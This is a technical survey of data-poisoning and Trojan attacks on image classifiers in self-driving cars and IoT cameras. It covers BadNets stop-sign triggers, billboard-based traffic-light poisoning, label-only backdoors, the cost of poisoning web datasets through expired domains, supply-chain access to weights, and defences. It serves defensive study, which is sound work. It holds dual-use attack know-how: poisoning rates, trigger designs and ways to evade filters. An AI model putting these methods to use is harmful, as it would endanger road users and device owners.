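# Threat models for poisoning and Trojan attacks on image classifiers in self-driving vehicles and IoT devices

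## How fleets train, ship and run image classifiers, and what an attacker can change

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image, or part of one, to a category such as "stop sign". Self-driving vehicles use classifiers to identify what is on the road. Many Internet of Things (IoT) devices, which are everyday machines that connect to a network, also use them. For example, a doorbell camera may use one to distinguish people from cats, and a camera over a junction may use one to count lorries. Operators usually train one model on central servers, copy it to every device and replace it from time to time over the network. A fleet is the set of one operator's devices that run the same model or versions of it.

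An attacker can make these devices err by tampering with the model before it reaches them. Poisoning means corrupting the training data, or the training contributions that devices send in, so that the resulting model makes errors. A Trojan, which many researchers call a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour in the model that stays dormant until a visual trigger appears, such as a sticker or an object. In both cases, every device that installs the model also gets the fault.

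### From the roadside to the model and back

Two invented fleets serve as the example from here on. A carmaker has 100,000 cars on the road, all with the same traffic-sign model. A security company has 1,000,000 cameras with a much smaller, compressed model. The firms are unrelated, but both models started from the same pretrained network, which someone else had trained on a large general collection of images and put online.

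The cars record far more video than they can upload, so onboard software typically selects moments that look useful, such as when the driver braked for something the model had missed. At the carmaker, people draw a box around each sign and name its type, or a larger program does this and people check a sample. The carmaker can also get labels from contractors and use public datasets to fill gaps.

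Engineers then adapt the pretrained network to the labelled signs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) contrasts weeks of training from scratch on many processors with a few hours of adapting a pretrained network on one. The engineers test the model on images they kept out of training, then compress it until it fits the chip. They do this by storing each weight (a number that the network learns) with fewer bits, or by removing weights that contribute little. The cameras' models need heavy compression. Unless the engineers test again afterwards, they ship a model that differs slightly from the one they tested.

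Before release, the operator signs the file by using a secret key to compute a short code that any device can check with a public key. A valid signature proves that the file came from the holder of the key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. It does not rule out earlier tampering, so a file whose weights already contain a Trojan still ships with a valid signature. The update channel consists of the servers, keys, messages and device software that deliver the file.

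Cars and cameras also send back error reports and new images, which guide the next round of training. In federated learning, the devices do part of the training and send a server their changes to the model instead of their data. The server then combines the changes.

At nearly every step, someone outside the engineering team can alter something that ends up in the model. A passer-by can alter a road scene, a contractor can alter a label, and the publisher of the pretrained network can alter its weights. Each of these is a capability, meaning something the attacker can read, change or send. An attacker may also send a fake update request, a false message meant to get a model changed, to either a device or the operator. A device may receive an instruction to install something the operator never released, or the operator may receive a report or training contribution that leads it to retrain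 on false evidence.

The entry points differ in reach, which is the share of devices that one successful attack can affect. A Trojan in the sign model reaches all 100,000 cars, although it does nothing in a car that never passes a trigger. A Trojan in the pretrained network might reach both the cars and the cameras. This is a reason to look beyond a single fleet to the ecosystem, which consists of one or more fleets and the data sources, suppliers, update servers and people they depend on.

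### Where the classifier sits

*Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) divides driving software into two designs, modular and end-to-end. Modular software splits the work into parts such as recognising objects, predicting where they will go and planning a route, with one or more models for each. The classifier is part of an object detector, which either proposes regions of the image and then classifies them, as Faster R-CNN does, or predicts position and category in one pass, as YOLO does. End-to-end software uses one model or a group of models to turn sensor data into a driving decision, so a stop sign may affect braking without any module explicitly classifying it.

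Larger networks that do several jobs at once have since made the modules less separate. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, lists vision transformers among the networks now used for tracking and trajectory prediction. It also describes designs that merge features from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into one bird's-eye view, which detection, classification and tracking then share. Merging this early weakens security because a disturbance in one sensor can spread through the shared view before the system has compared the sensors. A design that merges only the final decisions can still check them against each other.

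Cars differ in how many sensors they can cross-check. Gupta and Passerone give indicative figures of 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for recent Teslas, and 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars for Waymo's sixth-generation system. The difference may matter less for traffic signs. According to the same survey, cameras are used to recognize signs, while lidar and radar supply shape, distance and speed, so a car with many sensors may still rely on its cameras alone to read a sign. Security and traffic cameras are simpler. They often have a single lens and a small chip, and their output goes into an alert or a count.

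### What poisoning does to training

Call the training set D. It consists of images x with labels z, and training searches for the parameters Θ that make the total error on D as small as possible:

Θ(D) = arg min over Θ of Σ L(F_Θ(x), z), summed over all pairs (x, z) in D

F_Θ is the network with parameters Θ, and the loss L measures how far its answer lies from the label. A poisoner leaves this procedure alone and changes what goes into it. In Gupta and Passerone's notation the training set becomes

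D′ = D ∪ Δ, with |Δ| ≤ ε

where Δ is the attacker's material, |Δ| the number of samples in it and ε the attacker's budget. If the carmaker trains on two million images and a dishonest contractor can slip in 2,000, the budget is a tenth of one per cent. Within it the attacker looks for the Δ that gives the model trained on D′ the highest loss on some set of inputs, while D′ stays similar enough to D to pass the operator's checks. (Strictly, a union only adds samples. Gupta and Passerone also count altered and mislabelled images in Δ, and elsewhere mention deletion, for which one would have to subtract something from D as well.)

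An attacker who wants to make the model worse on all ordinary road scenes generally needs broad access to the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, observes that this kind of damage is also hard to hide, since accuracy and the other standard measures drop. A targeted attack aims to cause errors only on a narrow set of inputs, such as one type of sign in one country. It can succeed with a small number of well-chosen samples and hardly changes average accuracy.

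A targeted poisoning attack can still be easy to detect. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues on collaborative training, in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. Anyone who tested that model on ordinary images of the class would have noticed the errors.

A Trojan avoids detection in testing by tying the error to a cue that ordinary test images do not contain. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020), which describes a research tool for producing Trojaned models in bulk, defines the trigger as a characteristic of the input that the model can recognise, and the Trojan as the model's alternate behaviour when that characteristic is present. An attacker can insert a Trojan by poisoning the training data or by changing the model's weights directly. The trigger has to be rare in normal operation,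 or accidental activations will expose the Trojan.

Two numbers describe how well a Trojan works, and a report of one without the other is close to useless:

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without a trigger, that the model classifies correctly.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

A model that labels every image as a speed-limit sign has a perfect attack success rate but would never pass testing. Karra and colleagues also measure clean accuracy separately for the classes whose training images the attacker added triggers to, because an overall average can hide a drop in one class.

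### The stop sign in BadNets

Nine years ago, Gu and colleagues ran the experiment that made Trojans in image classifiers widely known. In their scenario, a customer sends a network design and training data to an outside firm, and accepts the trained model if it is accurate enough on private test images. The firm is the attacker, and it can do anything it likes during training, but it cannot change the network's design and does not have the test images.

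The BadNets paper first tested its attack on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in a corner as the trigger. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. The paper's next test used a Faster R-CNN detector and 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The researchers poisoned the training set by pasting the trigger onto copies of training images and changing the labels, so that a stop sign with a sticker was labelled as a speed-limit sign.

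| Model | Clean accuracy, average | Clean, stop signs | Clean, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 90.0% | 89.7% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 87.8% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 88.4% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Each Trojaned model classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues report that triggers like the yellow note reduce accuracy by less than 1%, and the averages for the square and the flower support that. On speed-limit signs, however, all three Trojaned models were 3.6 to 12 points less accurate than the clean model. Chance may account for part of this difference, since only one model was trained per trigger. A customer who compared accuracy class by class would still have had reason to be suspicious, but only with a clean model for comparison,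 which someone who outsources training usually lacks.

A second version of the attack aimed to cause any wrong answer instead of a chosen one. With the yellow square present, the Trojaned model classified 1.3% of signs correctly. The square also lowered a clean model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, so an attack success rate needs to be compared with a clean model's results on the same stickered signs. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the Trojaned detector's last convolutional layer, one of the layers that pick out visual features, that became active only when the trigger was present. Training had in effect added a small sticker detector without changing the network's architecture.

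The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the Trojaned model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. People remember this result, but it comes from one photograph of one sign. The test did not include a moving car, a series of frames in which the sign grows larger, or a map that could contradict the camera. It does show that a model trained on triggers added by software can also respond to a paper one in daylight.

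A less famous experiment in the paper matters more for the two invented fleets. Gu and colleagues took a Trojaned US model, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the rest from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs, as a customer who downloads a pretrained network might do. The new model's accuracy on clean Swedish signs was 74.9%, slightly above the 72.7% of a model from an honest source. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the model from the honest source. A strengthened version of the Trojan reduced accuracy with the trigger present to 45.1%, but also lowered clean accuracy to 68.3%.

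Part of a Trojan can therefore survive when a customer retrains the model on clean data. In this experiment, the surviving part lowered the model's accuracy but did not make it give an answer the attacker had chosen. The setup favoured the attacker because the convolutional layers, which contain the neurons that detect the sticker, were left unchanged. The experiment did not test what happens when a camera maker retrains every layer and then compresses the model. It also used a small detector from 2017, so it does not establish how the large shared networks in current vehicles behave.

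### Fooling an intact model

Much of the work on deceiving vehicle cameras concerns evasion attacks rather than poisoning or Trojans. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters what the camera captures but doesn't tamper with the model or its training. Gupta and Passerone report one such case, in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the classifier read it as 80 km/h.

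Evasion and Trojan attacks can look identical, with a sticker on a sign causing a wrong answer, but the weakness comes from different places. An evader has to search for a pattern that an honest model already handles badly. Gu and colleagues compare such patterns to bugs in a non-malicious model. A Trojan attacker first chooses a trigger, which may be inconspicuous, and then trains the model to respond to it. Cleaning the training data or changing supplier therefore does not stop evasion. Gu and colleagues expect Trojans to remain a threat even if someone solves evasion, because neural networks are meant to treat inputs with particular properties in a special way.

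### Stating the threat

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and what the analyst assumes is safe. The current edition of the NIST taxonomy, from March 2025, defines terms for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker may want to make a system unusable (availability), make it produce wrong answers that suit the attacker (integrity), or extract confidential information (privacy). Poisoning that causes general damage counts as an availability attack, while Trojans and attacks that cause targeted errors count as integrity attacks.

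An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, meaning full knowledge of the training data and the network, to black-box, meaning little or no knowledge and at most the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but argue that white-box attacks are worth studying because they test a system against the worst case.

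As for capabilities, they list six, and most have an obvious owner in the example:

- Control of training data belongs to anyone whose images or labels reach the carmaker.
- "Label limit" is really a restriction. Somebody who places an object at the roadside can get it into the images, but the carmaker's own people decide what to call it.
- The publisher of the pretrained network has control of the model, and so does a device that sends false changes in federated learning.
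- Control of source code covers the training program and the libraries it uses.
- Query access means being able to submit inputs and see the results, as a patient car owner might.
- Control of test data means altering what the deployed model receives, by putting a sticker on a sign for instance.

Vassilev and colleagues describe Trojans planted through poisoned data as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Someone must corrupt the training, and someone must later put the trigger in front of a camera, possibly years afterwards and in another country. BadNets assumes the attacker runs the whole training process. The invented carmaker trains its own model, so an attacker with the same goal would have to start from a weaker position, such as a contractor's access to some of the labels.

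Gupta and Passerone sort eight types of attack on vehicle vision by the access they require. Evasion and many forms of message interception need little access, often just a line of sight or an exposed connection. Stealing a copy of a model, or finding out whether a given image was in its training set, takes repeated queries. Poisoning and what they call logic corruption, which includes Trojans, generally require privileged access to the data or model pipeline. The other two types are theft of stored data and side-channel attacks, which read secrets from power use or timing. They add that attacks on the model are harder to begin, but one compromised component can be used against many vehicles. They conclude that the camera's input is the most exposed point in practice. Among attacks on the model, they consider logic corruption the most direct danger to safety, because it can change the model's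 decisions while the vehicle is in use and an attacker can trigger it on demand, for instance through a Trojan.

That ranking is a reasoned judgement from the literature, not based on incident counts, and it seems to understate the risk of poisoning for a fleet. Cars gather training images on public roads, so a person can influence what they film without privileged access, although getting a useful label attached to those images is a separate difficulty.

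Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training. Their examples involve neither vehicles nor cameras. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of contact in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone fed the malware-scanning service VirusTotal near-copies of a ransomware family until it misclassified the real ransomware. All of these systems kept learning from whatever outsiders sent them. A fleet that retrains on its own uploads also learns from outside input, but more slowly and after labellers have handled the data.

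## Poisoning through road scenes, labels and public datasets

An attacker with no access to the carmaker's model can still try to poison its training data. An outsider could alter a junction that the cars film, a contractor could falsify labels, and a stranger could place images in a public dataset that the carmaker or a supplier downloads. None of them controls the training, and each relies on someone else to add the altered data to the training set.

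### Wrong labels and correct labels

Each attacker's options depend on who writes the label. In wrong-label poisoning, usually called dirty-label, the label doesn't match the image, as with the stickered stop signs in BadNets. Anyone who compared one of those images with its label could have spotted the error. In correct-label poisoning, or clean-label, the label is true, and something else in the image causes the model to err. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the effect as subtle interference with the features a model learns, with no explicit link between a trigger and a false label.

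Correct-label poisoning requires no influence over labelling. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, made it work reliably with about 50 altered images. They pointed out that an attacker could leave such images on the web for a data-collection program to find.

*HalluProbe* (2026) reports that correct-label attacks are usually weaker than wrong-label ones, but that filters which look for inconsistent labels work less well against them. How much weaker they are depends heavily on the method. *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) poisoned 0.1% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as trucks and dogs. An older correct-label method had an attack success rate of 7.28%, while an improved one reached 82.29%. The improved method also beat the wrong-label attacks in the comparison, possibly because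 so few triggered images gave the model little chance to learn the false link.

### Screens at a junction

An outsider's change to a road scene reaches training only if a fleet car passes while the change is in view, the car's software picks that moment for upload, and the image survives the carmaker's filtering. Somebody then labels the image, usually honestly. If the outsider puts a sticker on a stop sign, the labeller still writes "stop sign", and the model learns that stop signs sometimes have stickers. The outsider therefore needs an attack that works with correct labels.

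*Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) describes a poisoning attack on traffic-light classifiers. A car's classifier has been trained on the lights in one town and is being retrained in another, where they look different. The attacker installs electronic billboards near some of the new town's lights, or buys advertising space on them. During retraining, each billboard shows a dog, a cat or a fish depending on the colour of the light. The labeller always records the true colour, but the model can now predict the label from the animal as well as from the lamp. Once the cars are using the retrained classifier, the attacker swaps the pictures so that each animal appears with a different colour than it did in training.

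The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 24 lights in the first town and 37 in the second. The second town supplied 12,400 training images of each colour, all from within 35 metres of a light. Before retraining, the model's accuracy was 99.57% in the first town and 65.51% in the second. Retraining on honest images raised the second figure to 98.25%, even when billboards stood beside the lights in the test. Retraining with the bait in place gave these results after the switch:

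| Lights with billboards during retraining | Accuracy with switched billboards at the same lights | Accuracy with switched billboards at other lights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% | 73% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% | 63% |
| 37 of 37 | 33.89% | – |

Three billboards were enough to make the model misread almost a quarter of the lights, and the effect extended to junctions that had no billboard during training. A model that relied only on the animals would have been wrong every time after the switch, so even the model trained in the fully baited town still made some use of the lamps. Moving the billboards a few metres or changing the pictures made little difference. Retraining only the last layers, about a fifth of the network's weights, weakened the attack but did not stop it. With 18 baited lights, accuracy at those lights was 73.7%, compared with 62.4%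 when the whole network was retrained.

Patel and colleagues do not report how the poisoned models performed at lights without a switched billboard. This matters because a carmaker would notice a model that had become worse everywhere. The models probably had not, since the lamps and labels always agreed in training. Testing on images held back from the baited junctions would not reveal the attack either, because those images also contain the bait.

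Some of the experiment's assumptions fit a large fleet poorly. It retrained the classifier on images from one town alone, whereas a carmaker with 100,000 cars would more plausibly combine that town's images with those from hundreds of others. The simulated car also recorded 60 frames a second. Real cars upload only selected moments, though a model that misreads a third of a town's lights would still trigger many uploads. After the first good update, cars would upload fewer images of the same junctions, giving the attacker less opportunity, unless a bright billboard itself confuses the model and triggers more uploads.

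The model in the experiment also took the whole camera image as input. A detector that classifies only a small region around the lamp would receive much less of a billboard several metres away. End-to-end driving software, which uses the full scene, is closer to what Patel and colleagues tested. The most plausible assumption is that the labeller is honest, because the attack works the same way whether a person or a larger program supplies the label, as long as the label is correct.

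An attacker would also have to synchronize the pictures with the signals for weeks and return later to make the switch. Someone who controls a screen at a junction could more simply use an evasion attack. Gupta and Passerone describe such attacks, in which electronic displays showed fake pedestrians or incorrect speed limits. These can make a car brake or speed even if its model has not been poisoned. Bait and Switch would appeal mainly to an attacker who wanted the fault to persist in the model and work in other places.

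### A dishonest labeller

Unlike an outsider, a labeling contractor receives images from the carmaker and chooses their labels. The false labels must still pass the carmaker's spot checks. Contractors who only return labels also cannot add a trigger to the images, so to plant a Trojan they need something already in the images that can serve as one.

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) introduced FLIP, an attack that plants a Trojan by changing only the labels of training images. One of the paper's scenarios is crowd-sourced annotation. The attacker first trains their own models with the desired Trojan, then uses them to work out which false labels would make a newly trained model behave the same way. This requires a copy of the training images and considerable computing power, so a contracting firm could carry out the attack but a casual annotator could not.

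Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10. They flipped 1,500 of 50,000 labels, or 3%, and the model then classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer. Clean accuracy fell by about three points.

Two details make this attack less alarming for a fleet. First, the trigger was a faint pattern across nearly every pixel, which an attacker can't put on a road sign. With a small patch in one corner, the success rate was only 32.4%, compared with the 99.9% originally reported for patches in all four corners. Second, 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped labels were on images of trucks. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of trucks, so about a quarter of them had a wrong label. Someone who checked 20 of these images at random would fail to find a wrong label only about once in 400 tries. Across all classes, however, the error rate was 3%,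 which could pass for carelessness, so the carmaker needs to check samples from each class separately.

A more practical trigger for the contractor may be something that already occurs in the photographs. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker picks a feature that some training images share and falsifies those images' labels. Any later image that naturally contains the feature can set off the Trojan. The attacker does not have to place anything on the road, but has less control over when the fault appears. If the feature is common, the fault would be discovered quickly.

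### Detectors and lanes

The label-only experiments used photographs of single objects. Poison may not work as well on an object detector, depending on the detector. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tested existing wrong-label attacks on traffic signs and found that earlier evaluations had overstated their effectiveness. The usual attack success rate counts an attack as successful even when the detector reports two signs in the same place, one with the attacker's label and one with the true label.

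A poisoned Faster R-CNN, the older type of detector that BadNets used, gave the attacker's label to 95.7% of triggered signs but still gave the true label to 85.7%. YOLOv5 gave the true label to only 3.1%. On photographs of real signs with physical triggers, YOLOv5 gave the attacker's label to 82.1% and the true label to 21.8%. A car's response to two contradictory labels depends on the software that receives them.

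Attempts to make signs disappear from the output were even less reliable. One such attack succeeded on 61.9% of signs with one detector and 4.0% with another, when the trigger's position was the same in training and testing. Even when the researchers poisoned every eligible training image, two of the four detectors still gave duplicate labels, and raising the share of poisoned images in the disappearance attacks badly damaged ordinary performance. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to put a strong Trojan in a detector. Their own stronger attack changes the training procedure, which none of the attackers in this section can do.

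Results on lane detection look better for the attacker. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who has access to the original training data and knows which model the victim will use. They poisoned 10% of the training images, with mud or a traffic cone on the road as the trigger and false lane positions as the labels. Across four models, average success rates with mud ranged from 66.5% to 76.4% on a dataset of complex urban scenes and from 80.7% to 95.4% on a motorway dataset. They then placed real cones on closed roads and took 100 photographs, on which the attack had a 57% success rate.

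### Images from the public web

Many large image collections, the kind used to pretrain both fleets' network, are lists of web addresses with captions, and each new user downloads the pictures from those addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that some of the domains on these lists had expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and serve a different picture from the old address. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined.

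This attacker can change the picture but not the caption, the reverse of the contractor's position. The attacker has to buy the expired domain before the victim downloads the images, and the pictures have to pass any filtering. Whatever the pretrained network learns from them must then survive when the carmaker retrains it on its own images. Retraining of this kind weakened the Trojan in the BadNets experiment with Swedish signs. A driving dataset that its maintainers distribute as one fixed archive does not have the expired-domain problem. An attacker would have to insert material before publication or break into the server.

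Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind when they published. They also describe a variant for sites such as Wikipedia, where an attacker edits a page just before a scheduled copy. The malicious edit stays in the copy even though moderators usually undo vandalism on the site within minutes.

### What five junctions would buy

Suppose that the invented carmaker also trains a traffic-light model on one million images, and that an outsider alters five junctions. If 200 fleet cars pass each junction every day, and their software uploads one image from 1% of those passes, a month of work yields

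5 × 200 × 0.01 × 30 = 300 images, or 0.03% of the training set.

Most published experiments poison a far larger share of the data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, uses poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a driving world model, which predicts how a scene will develop, by adding training videos from which a delivery rider in a yellow helmet has vanished. The attack succeeded more often as the poisoned share rose from 2.5% to 5%, and the rider triggered the whole attack, through to the planned path, in 86.2% of cases.

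An attacker who wants to reduce accuracy overall may need to poison a very large share of the training images. In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) added faint patterns to correctly labelled images of German traffic signs. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 10.6% when every training image carried a pattern, but stayed above 90% when just 5% of the images were left clean.

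| Experiment | Task | Labels | Share poisoned | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hapuarachchi and colleagues | Traffic signs | Correct | 100% | Accuracy falls to 10.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | Lanes | Wrong | 10% | Average success 66.5–95.4% |
| Patel and colleagues | Traffic lights, one town | Correct | 8% of lights | Accuracy falls to 77% |
| *BadDreamer* | Predicted driving video | Not a labelling task | 2.5–5% | Success 86.2% |
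| Dey and Islam | CIFAR-10 | Wrong | 3% | Success 94.4–99.7% |
| *Hide in Plain Sight* | CIFAR-10 | Correct | 0.1% | Success 82.29% |

The outsider's 0.03% is less than one-eightieth of the smallest share in the table's driving experiments. The outsider's number of images is also small. If every light contributed equally, three baited lights out of 37 would account for about 3,000 of Patel and colleagues' training images, ten times as many as the five junctions supply.

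The attack could still work at this low share. *Hide in Plain Sight* used only about three times the outsider's share, and Carlini and colleagues cite certain attacks on uncurated web data that worked at 0.001%. Both involve digitally prepared images, though, and an outsider with a billboard cannot adjust individual pixels. The share also depends on the size of the training set. If the carmaker adapted a regional model on only 10,000 local images, the same 300 would make up 3%, and the attack would be much more like Bait and Switch. Uploading short clips instead of single images would also raise the count, but most of the extra frames would be nearly identical.

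If the 3% from CIFAR-10 carried over to one million images, the contractor would have to falsify 30,000 labels. For a firm that labelled a tenth of the set, that would be 30% of its work. The firm could falsify fewer labels by targeting one rare sign, where a few hundred might be a large part of the class, but a check of that class would then find them more easily.

### Filtering and provenance

De-duplication would hurt the outsider most, because the 300 images repeatedly show the same five junctions. If the carmaker kept one image of each junction for every combination of three lamp colours and four lighting conditions, 60 would remain, or 0.006% of the original million. A filter that compares labels with images would remove none of the 300, because their labels are correct.

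Label filters are more useful against the contractor, provided that they do not rely on the poisoned model itself. Dey and Islam tested a check that compares each image's label with those of similar images. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means that it ranked all false labels above true ones. When dogs were mislabelled as cats, the check scored 0.546 using the poisoned model to measure similarity, because that model had been trained to fit the false labels. It scored 0.967 using a public network that had not been trained on them.

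Their best filter, which compares an image with the typical member of each class, deleted 6% of the training set in the truck case and cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. On three pairs of classes that look more alike, such as dogs and cats, the success rate was still about 24%. The filter may well have the same weakness with speed-limit signs that differ by one digit. When an attacker who knew about the filter chose false labels to evade it, it caught only 1.4% of them.

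Filters for altered images also have limits. Liao and colleagues asked a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to look for anomalies in 100 poisoned road scenes. It flagged 6% of those with cones, which are ordinary objects on a road, and 3% of those with mud. Checking whether the labelled lanes followed the painted lines might have worked better, since one version of the attack placed the false labels 60 pixels to the side. Hapuarachchi and colleagues trained a detector that recognised over 99% of their faint patterns, but it learned from thousands of examples of the same attack. A carmaker facing a new attack would not have those examples.

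Provenance records help the carmaker deal with some of the poisoning that filters miss. For each image, it can store a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the file does) and record which car took the image, where and when, why the software selected it, and who labelled it. It can then cap how much any one junction or contractor contributes and compare error rates between contractors. If it later discovers a bad source, it can retrain without that source's images.

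For web collections, Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers publish a hash of every image, so that a replaced image fails the check. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. The check also rejects harmless copies that a website has resized or recompressed, and it accepts any image that was already poisoned when the maintainer computed the hashes. Records from the cars have a similar limit. They can prove which camera filmed a junction and when, but not that a billboard in the scene was an ordinary advertisement.

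## Trojans placed in the weights by a supplier or on the device

Records of where each training image came from do not protect against an attacker who changes the model's weights directly. This attacker can train a Trojan on their own computers without poisoning the carmaker's data, test it until it works, and put the altered weights where the fleet will use them. Before release, they might supply a pretrained network, work on the training, or control a tool that processes the finished model. After release, they have to break into a car or camera, or cause errors in its memory.

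### Who can write to the model before release

*A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes how an outside party can gain control of the weights by running the training or providing a pretrained network. An insider at the carmaker may have the same control if they have permission to replace a stored model before the company signs it.

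Ordinary software gives attackers a less direct route. A program library that the carmaker uses in training usually runs with the same permissions as the training program, so whoever controls the library can alter the weights that the program saves. Haque, Erfan and colleagues (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*, divide this supply chain into six parts:

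- open-source libraries
- commercial modules, such as mapping services
- the manufacturer's own code
- the systems that build and test the software
- distribution and updates
- cloud services that support the cars in operation

Researchers scanned three open-source driving systems for known vulnerabilities. Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, had 1,532 components, of which 84 had known vulnerabilities, 10 of them critical. One high-severity flaw was in a package that unpacks archives. A specially made archive could overwrite files outside the intended folder, and on a build server one of those files could be a model. The same type of scan found three vulnerabilities in openpilot, a driver-assistance system, and none in the core of Autoware. A second scanner also reported no vulnerable libraries in Autoware, but it had not examined any libraries there.

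These counts are weak evidence about Trojans. The vulnerable Apollo packages that Haque and colleagues highlight are all JavaScript packages, which are more likely to belong to a web interface than to the car's vision software. The scans covered code and libraries, not model files, and did not establish who could write to a model. A scanner that looks for known programming flaws would not detect a Trojan in a model's weights.

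The evidence that attackers use this route is better for software in general. Haque and colleagues cite a catalogue of 107 ways to attack a software supply chain, linked to 94 real incidents, and a study that found 4,669 malicious files in PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. They describe no case of someone using such access to plant a Trojan in a vehicle's model.

### Surviving further training

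The carmaker retrains the pretrained network on its own images, which may or may not remove a Trojan. Training adjusts a weight w by roughly

change in w = −η · a · δ

where a is the signal that enters through the weight, δ measures how the receiving neuron affects the error, and η sets the size of the step. Consider a neuron that responds only to the attacker's trigger and outputs zero on clean images. For the weights leading out of it, a is zero. For the weights leading into it, δ is zero in many common designs, because small changes to those weights do not affect the output. Clean images therefore give training no reason to change either set.

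Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. This removes an unused detector, but slowly. If each step shrinks its weights by one part in a million, they keep about 90% of their original size after 100,000 steps.

Real Trojans are rarely this separate from the rest of the network. Neurons that respond to the trigger may also respond to ordinary features, in which case retraining changes them. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) mentions retraining as one way to remove Trojans before deployment. Replacing the final layers can also break the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer, as happened with the Swedish signs in BadNets.

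The link is more likely to survive if the customer builds a new component on top of the Trojaned network and trains it to rely on that network's output. *BadDreamer*, the attack on a driving world model in which a delivery rider vanishes, tested this arrangement. The researchers retrained VaViM, a public video-prediction model, on 28,130 short clips from a driving dataset, each with four frames to observe and four to predict. In the poisoned clips, they inserted an oncoming rider in a yellow helmet into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, so the model learned that the rider would disappear.

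They then froze the video model and trained a separate program to plan the car's path from the video model's internal representation of the future. The planner's training examples contained no false paths. The table gives the share of test cases with each outcome when the rider was visible in all four observed frames.

| Outcome | Clean video model | 2.5% of clips poisoned | 5% of clips poisoned |
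|---|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from the predicted video | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Planned path continues when the car should yield | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| Both | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

Training the planner without tampering did not remove the Trojan from the component it relies on. The system failed in 86.2% of cases with 5% poisoning and in 12.5% when clean, so the Trojan accounts for about 74 percentage points of the failure rate.

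The BadDreamer attacker poisons training data and never writes to the weights. The finished video model still poses the same risk as a Trojaned network from a supplier, because another team could download it and train a planner on it. The researchers kept the video model fixed while training the planner, which favoured the attacker, since a company that retrained both together might weaken the Trojan.

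### From classifiers to predicted video

Like a Trojan in a classifier, BadDreamer's Trojan stays dormant on ordinary inputs. When the rider was absent, the poisoned models produced slightly better video and planned slightly more accurate paths than the clean model. A developer who compared only these scores would have had no reason to reject the poisoned models.

The training data are harder to check than road-sign images, however, because they have no labels that someone can compare with the picture. A video model learns from the frames that come next, and in the poisoned clips those frames are genuine recordings, so inspecting them alone doesn't reveal the poisoning. A useful check would have to compare the two halves of a clip and look for road users who vanish without leaving the scene or passing behind something.

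The video model also responded more reliably when the rider stayed in view. The success rate for the whole attack fell from 86.2% to 64.8% when the test included clips in which the rider appeared in only some of the observed frames. A brief appearance of the trigger may be enough for a classifier that handles each image separately.

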